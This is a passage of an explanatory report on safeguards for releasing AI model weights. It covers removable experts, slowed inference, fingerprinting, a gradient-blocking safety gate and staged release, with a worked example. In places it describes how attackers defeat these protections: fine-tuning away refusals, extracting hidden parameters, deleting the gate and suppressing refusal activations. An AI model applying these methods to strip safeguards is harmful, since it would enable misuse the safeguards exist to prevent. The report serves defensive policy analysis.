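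*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies the idea throughout pretraining and explains why missing labels do little harm. Once labelled documents have determined which parameters store a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject mostly update the same parameters. The results barely worsened when up to 20 percent of the unwanted documents had no label. This is an advantage over filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because the model then learns from every document the filter misses. The developer also gets a full version for authorised users from the same training run.

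Both methods have to begin with an untrained model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, move knowledge that a finished mixture-of-experts model already has. Their method, REX, works as follows:

1. Find the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. Copy eight of them in each layer as new, removable experts, and weaken the originals.
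2. Train the new experts on hazardous text only and the original experts on general text only. At the same time, teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Cut out the new experts.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

Without the removable experts, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on the biology test WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent (guessing would give 25). Putting them back raised it to 80.8 percent. Anyone who steals the experts can restore nearly all of the lost performance, as with a stolen key, though the experts are a much larger file.

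Jin and colleagues report that removing the experts changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. However, the public version scored 77.2, which is 5.2 points lower than the original model's 82.4. Much of the loss was in biology and health, which harmless users also need.

They also tested whether the knowledge came back after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores before and after this fine-tuning.

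| Model | Original | RMU alone | REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

The RMU results are a reason for caution about unlearning. After training on data unrelated to biology, Qwen3.5 regained 87 percent of what RMU had removed, and Intern-S2 regained 97 percent.

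The REX results are less informative about attackers than they look. The researchers fine-tuned the RMU models directly. For REX, they put the removable experts back, fine-tuned the complete model and then cut the experts out again, which also removed whatever those experts had relearned. This shows that a developer can keep improving a model before release without most of the dangerous knowledge coming back. But the public version that an attacker would download has no removable experts, so whatever it relearns during fine-tuning stays in the model.

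Much of the knowledge may also remain in the public version. On Intern-S2, removing the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3 percent. The RMU step, intended as a light clean-up, then lowered it to 29.6 percent. Because RMU alone wears off quickly, that part of the protection is probably fragile. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by comparison, withstood long training on biology papers.

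### Slowing users down or catching them later

Two other proposals let people run the whole model but try to limit abuse. *Taylor Unswift* proposes TaylorMLP, which replaces some of the weights with a mathematical expansion. The developer can add terms to the expansion to make each token slower to compute without changing the output. This delay would hinder someone generating millions of messages much more than someone asking one dangerous question. Yang, Tang and colleagues also found that an attacker could extract the original parameters from the expansion and use them to run the model without the delay.

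OML, proposed by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, is meant for owners who want to publish a model and still earn money from it. Its first version trains secret questions and answers into the model. An owner who suspects that a company is running the model without permission can ask the company's service these questions and check for the expected answers. Matching answers might support a claim against the company, but this method cannot reveal someone who uses the model privately.

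### A locked safety component

The last design publishes nearly all the weights for others to train and tries to lock only a part that protects the model's refusals. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this part a Unidirectional Safety Gate. It sits after the last main layer and is supposed to let the model learn from harmless examples but not from harmful ones.

The gate takes the list of numbers h that the layer produces for each token and computes

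(hWhᵀ)h

where W is a fixed matrix. The expression in brackets is a single number, so the gate only makes h longer or shorter, and a second component then undoes the change. The model's answers stay the same. During training, however, every part of the signal that passes back through the gate contains the factor hW. The developer chooses W so that hW is close to zero for a collection of harmful examples.

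Suppose the harmful examples all give h = (1, 0), and W keeps only the second number. Then hW = (0, 0), and the earlier layers learn nothing from them. A harmless example with h = (1, 2) gives (0, 2), so the earlier layers can learn from it. In practice, the gate blocks any example whose hW is small enough compared with h.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples from JailbreakBench. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1 to 74 percent without the gate and stayed at 1 percent with it. But they had built the gate from the same 100 examples and set it to block all of them, so the model could not learn anything from the attack. An attacker would use examples that the developer has never seen, and Huang and colleagues warn that any that get through gradually weaken the gate.

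The gate can also block honest users. On BeaverTails, a harder dataset, it let through only 79 percent of the safe examples for one model and 69 percent for the other.

A more basic problem is that the attacker owns the computer and can remove the gate. The gate and the component that undoes it cancel out, so deleting both leaves the original model, which can then be trained. Huang and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model. They suggest merging the gate with neighbouring calculations to make it harder to remove, but they discuss this only in theory. The gate also acts only during training, so it would not stop someone from suppressing the activations associated with refusal, the other method that Dombrowski and colleagues describe.

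## Releasing access in stages

A developer who doubts that a lock or a missing module will prevent misuse can keep all the weights private at first and widen access in steps, using what it learns at each step to decide on the next.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It therefore published the smallest of four versions first and the largest nine months later, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

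| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing weights |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

In the meantime, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It sorted possible abusers into three groups: people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. Some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, but most seemed to be reacting to press coverage and knew little about machine learning. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI found no code for carrying out any of the ideas.

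This evidence mostly concerns the first two groups, because state agencies don't plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by such agencies.

OpenAI also gave four research organisations early access to the larger models. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts out of 10. According to OpenAI, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI became more willing to release the largest model because it scored only slightly higher than the second largest.

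Researchers at another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI still published the largest model. It had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plans, but it had not said which findings would.

The detector correctly identified about 95 percent of the largest model's texts. OpenAI thought a usable system might need at least 99.9 percent accuracy, and an example shows why. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector judges 95 percent of each kind correctly, it flags 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones.

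By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a model of the largest size. By November, others had released larger models, so the final delay probably did little to limit access to such models. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also released a model in stages, praised the intention but told MIT Technology Review that he would "question whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied in effect that the field would one day need precedents for handling dangerous research and had to start creating them.

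### How the meaning widened

With GPT-2, OpenAI studied how people used a small model and tried to predict what they would do with a larger one.

Today "staged release" more often means gradually widening access to the same model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the record of a 2024 meeting at Columbia University, gives the example of giving auditors and expert testers access before the public. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests releasing research papers and the general architecture first, then an API, and finally the weights.

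The newer method produces evidence about the right model, but only while the model is hosted, when the developer can close users' accounts and filters block some of their requests. The developer loses both controls once the weights are public.

### From first access to open weights

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) gives the fullest recent description of the stages. The company, which both hosts fine-tuning and publishes weights, recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. The table covers the stages the company discusses. White-box access means being able to inspect and change a model's weights and activations.

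| Stage | What the developer learns | What it can still revoke | What an abuser gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for a few vetted users | What experts can get the model to do | All access | Little, unless a vetted user is dishonest or careless |
| Monitored inference for the public | What people ask for and which filters fail | All access | Any harmful answers that get past the safeguards |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What people train the model to do | All access, except to adapters already downloaded | A model without refusals, or with a new skill, until the provider intervenes |
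| White-box access for vetted researchers | How the safeguards fail and what the model can do without them | Access to the developer's machines, but not copies of the weights | The whole model, if a copy leaks |
| Open weights | Only what users report or publish | Nothing | Permanent use without monitoring |

The first stage gives defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to the model so they could prepare. Security researchers do much the same when they report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish the details.

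Opening the hosted model to the public lets the developer see a much wider range of uses. But an abuser who expects the weights to be released later has good reason to wait, because anything they try on the hosted model could expose them. A few months with little observed misuse are therefore weak evidence that the weights would be safe to publish.

Hosted fine-tuning is closer to an open release. Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, lets users supply their own data, training loop and loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise). Thinking Machines accepts that this allows worse misuse than an inference API does, but considers it less risky than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor customers and cut off their access.

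Casper and colleagues add that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a stage would usually not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. They argue that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise what they are doing. This reasoning holds only if those users don't expect the developer to ban them or report them to the police. The developer would also be knowingly letting some people train harmful models. It could reduce that risk by completing suspicious training jobs and studying the results without letting the customer use them.

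White-box access supports research that the earlier stages cannot. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are by studying open weights directly. A developer can allow such work on its own machines and keep control of the files. If it sends researchers copies instead, it risks a leak, as Meta did with LLaMA. Solaiman calls restricted downloads unreliable because researchers share files within their circles, though she thinks the restriction still creates a barrier.

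Developers do not have to follow this order. A few researchers with white-box access may pose less risk than thousands of fine-tuning customers, so a developer could admit the researchers first. Thinking Machines also says the stages need not end in open weights.

The Chinese company Z.AI recently released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and finally published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so the company is describing its own conduct.

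### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines tested its own Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in three ways before publishing their weights.

The first was a set of internal tests of what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The tests also covered ordinary harmful requests, including some where the model could use tools. Another set paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Thinking Machines reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models.

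Four outside organisations then tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. They found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models. Where the tests concerned safeguards, they found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

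Thinking Machines did not expect refusals to survive an open release, so for the third test it fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The altered models still performed about as well as existing open models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines describes fine-tuning only for compliance, which is a narrower test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, which also included further training on biology and hacking. The account contains no scores, so readers cannot check how close the comparisons were.

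Apart from giving testers early access, the company skipped its own recommended stages when it released Inkling, making hosted fine-tuning and the weights available at the same time. It justified this by saying that models at least as strong in the dangerous subjects could already be downloaded. The argument is reasonable, but the company has still not shown how it would decide about a model that is stronger in those subjects than any already available to download.

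Thinking Machines admits that it does not yet know what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, or which changes in the model should halt the move. It also does not know how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

### Adapters that become usable later

Hosted fine-tuning has a delayed risk. Suppose a customer trains an adapter on a closed model and downloads it. The provider later notices something suspicious and closes the account, so the customer can't use the adapter without the base weights. If the developer or a thief publishes those weights six months later, the adapter will work for the customer and anyone else who has a copy.

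As with adapters published alone, the main concern is an adapter trained on scarce hazardous data. Publishing the base model then also lets people use a skill that the developer never put in it, and tests of the base model alone would miss that skill.

Whether customers can download their adapters is a safety decision. With a closed base model, the provider can fully revoke access only if the adapter never leaves its server. OpenAI runs its customers' fine-tuned models on its own servers, while developers who used Apple's toolkit kept their adapter files. Tinker mainly serves models whose weights are already public, so an adapter downloaded from it can usually be run right away on a public copy of the base. Thinking Machines lists the ability to revoke access as an advantage of hosted fine-tuning, but its account of the stages does not discuss downloads.

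A provider that intends to open a base later could keep all adapters on its servers until it has decided. Before publishing the base, it could run the stored adapters through its hazard tests to learn what customers had taught the model. This would burden honest customers, who could not move their work to another host in the meantime. They would also gain the most from the eventual release, since a hospital, for example, could then run its adapter on its own machines.

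Publishing a slightly different version of the base would give less protection, because the film-tagging adapters kept about half their benefit on an updated model.

### How much time a stage buys

Withholding weights delays an abuser only until someone else publishes a model that is good enough. A rough estimate of the delay is

time bought = min(S, L − g), or zero if g is larger than L

where

- S is the number of months the developer withholds the weights after the model is ready;
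- L is the number of months by which open models lag behind the best closed ones;
- g is the number of months by which this model already trails the best closed one.

Estimates of L have fallen. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, put it at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a later Epoch estimate of six months to a year. The table shows what a nine-month delay, the same length as GPT-2's, would achieve with different lags. The last row assumes that the lag has shrunk further, to four months.

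| Lag of open models | Model at the frontier | Model three months behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months bought | 9 months bought |
| 6 months | 6 months bought | 3 months bought |
| 4 months | 4 months bought | 1 month bought |

With a four-month lag, the developer of the model in the last column would withhold it for eight months after an equivalent became public. Those extra months would delay honest users but barely hinder abusers.

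The estimate has two main weaknesses. Lags on general tests may not match the lag on a particular hazardous skill, which can be longer if open developers filter their training data. The lag also depends partly on developers' choices. If every company publishes because its rivals are about to, the lag shrinks and each decision to publish looks harmless. Hosting a model first can also shorten the lag, because competitors can train open models on its answers.

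A comparable public model can make one company's caution useless. Özcan and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as a possible aid to weapons development, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published an update of R1 that outscored Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge, so the two models may have differed in the area that worried Anthropic. But if R1 was as capable there, keeping Opus 4's weights private would have protected very little.

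The delay also has to be long enough for defenders to prepare. Software companies can write and distribute many patches in four months, but defences against biological misuse, such as getting DNA suppliers to screen their orders, are likely to take much longer. The same delay could therefore help a lot with a model that is good at hacking and very little with one that is good at virology.

### What the standards require

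Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, set a fairly strict default in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They say a developer should begin with staged or structured access and publish the weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm. Before an open release, the developer's testers should also check whether further fine-tuning would undo the safeguards. The profile does not specify how long the period should be, and the absence of observed harm is hard to interpret for the reasons that applied to GPT-2. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

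Özcan and colleagues would let most models be open and restrict only frontier models that cross a danger threshold. If such a model has clear scientific value, verified researchers could download it under rules like those for medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access.

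Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards in place | Offer staged or restricted access, or an API, while it evaluates a release of the weights |
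| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats | Suspend the release |

The developer chooses a zone by weighing what the model can do after fine-tuning, who could use it, where it will run, and how well society could withstand the harm. The framework distinguishes four kinds of user, from ordinary people to organisations with resources like the developer's. An open release reaches all four at once. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for people who could not have done it themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower danger threshold for open models than for hosted ones.

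This is the most detailed of the proposals, but it relies on an overall judgement and gives no numbers, so two developers could honestly put the same model in different zones. Most of the controls that make a yellow-zone model's risks tolerable are lost when its weights are released. An open release therefore has to wait until the model is acceptable without them, either because the developer has changed it or because defences in the wider world have improved.

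Casper and colleagues treat staging as a set of unsolved technical problems, such as how to secure the hidden layers in split deployment, and do not offer a release rule. Their work is a useful check on the other proposals, which assume that the intermediate stages can be secured.

The developer makes most of the decisions in all of these proposals. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access.

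### The dispute over openness

Many advocates of open models object to the power a company holds during a staged release. The company decides which researchers count as vetted, which countries get access and when the next stage begins. Solaiman, who is not opposed to restrictions, warns that these decisions further concentrate power in large companies. A neutral board would help choose testers, but it would still control who gets access, and someone would have to appoint its members.

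Delay also disadvantages people who are not dangerous. Tse and colleagues list several groups that benefit from open weights: speakers of languages that companies neglect, organisations whose data cannot leave their premises, and security teams that need to adapt a model to their own systems. Supporters of staging reply that vetted defenders can have early access. That helps a large bank with a security department, but probably not a small hospital that nobody invited.

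*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) helped establish the argument from marginal risk. By this argument, there is no reason to delay a model that adds very little to existing dangers. Thinking Machines relied on it for Inkling. Tse and colleagues accept it in part and recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier, but they warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new model is 2 points more dangerous than the last public model, ten releases raise the level of danger by 20 points, even though each one passes a test that allows an increase of 3.

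Some of the disagreement comes from treating the choice as all or nothing. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that developers can often get the benefits they want from openness in other ways, and can use a staged release to see how people misuse and modify a model before opening it. This is persuasive for benefits such as outside testing, but less so for independence from the developer, which a hosted model cannot provide whatever its terms. Advocates who value that independence have reason to ask for a published date or a clear condition for the final stage, since a company could otherwise describe a permanently closed model as on its way to openness.

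### A decision worked through

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model, M. The company is mainly concerned about M's score on a test of 1,000 questions about finding errors in laboratory protocols. Human experts average 65 percent on this test. The numbers here are invented.

Before anyone outside gets access, the company writes down two rules. It will stop the release if M beats the best public model by more than 5 points when both have had the same training and tools. With 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts this difference by about 2 points, so a gap of more than 5 is probably real. The company will also keep the weights closed if M reaches the experts' 65 percent, whatever other companies have published.

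The company then fine-tunes both M and the best public model, making each as dangerous as it can. M scores 46 percent and the public model 44, so the first stage can begin.

Thirty security firms get access to M for six weeks and find 40 serious flaws in common software that public models miss, so the company halts the release. The software vendors fix these flaws, but M could still find others, so the firms repeat the search. They find three new flaws, two of which the best public model also finds, and the company decides to continue the release.

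During three months of public access, the filters block 9,000 requests about pathogens. How M would have answered them matters more than their number, because the filters won't exist after an open release. The company removes the refusals from a private copy of M, runs a sample of the blocked requests through it and asks biologists to compare its answers with a public model's. The company would stop the release if the biologists found M's answers clearly more useful, but they do not.

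In the hosted fine-tuning stage, the adapters stay on the company's servers. One customer trains on 20,000 private laboratory records, and M's score rises to 60 percent. The terms of service let the company use the records for safety tests, so it trains the best public model on them too. That model reaches 51 percent, 9 points below M, so the company halts the release again. Closing the account removes this customer's access, but other people may have similar records and could repeat the training on open weights.

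Four months later, a competitor publishes a stronger model that scores 58 percent after training on the same records. The gap is now only 2 points, so the company moves to the next stage and gives eight vetted researchers white-box access on its own machines. They combine the fine-tuned M with web search and better tools, and it scores 67 percent. The competitor's model reaches 66 percent with the same help.

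The first rule would now allow the company to publish M, but the second forbids it. Keeping the weights closed protects little while the competitor's model is available to everyone. Publishing them would give abusers a second expert-level model, and nobody could recall it even if hosting sites later removed the first.
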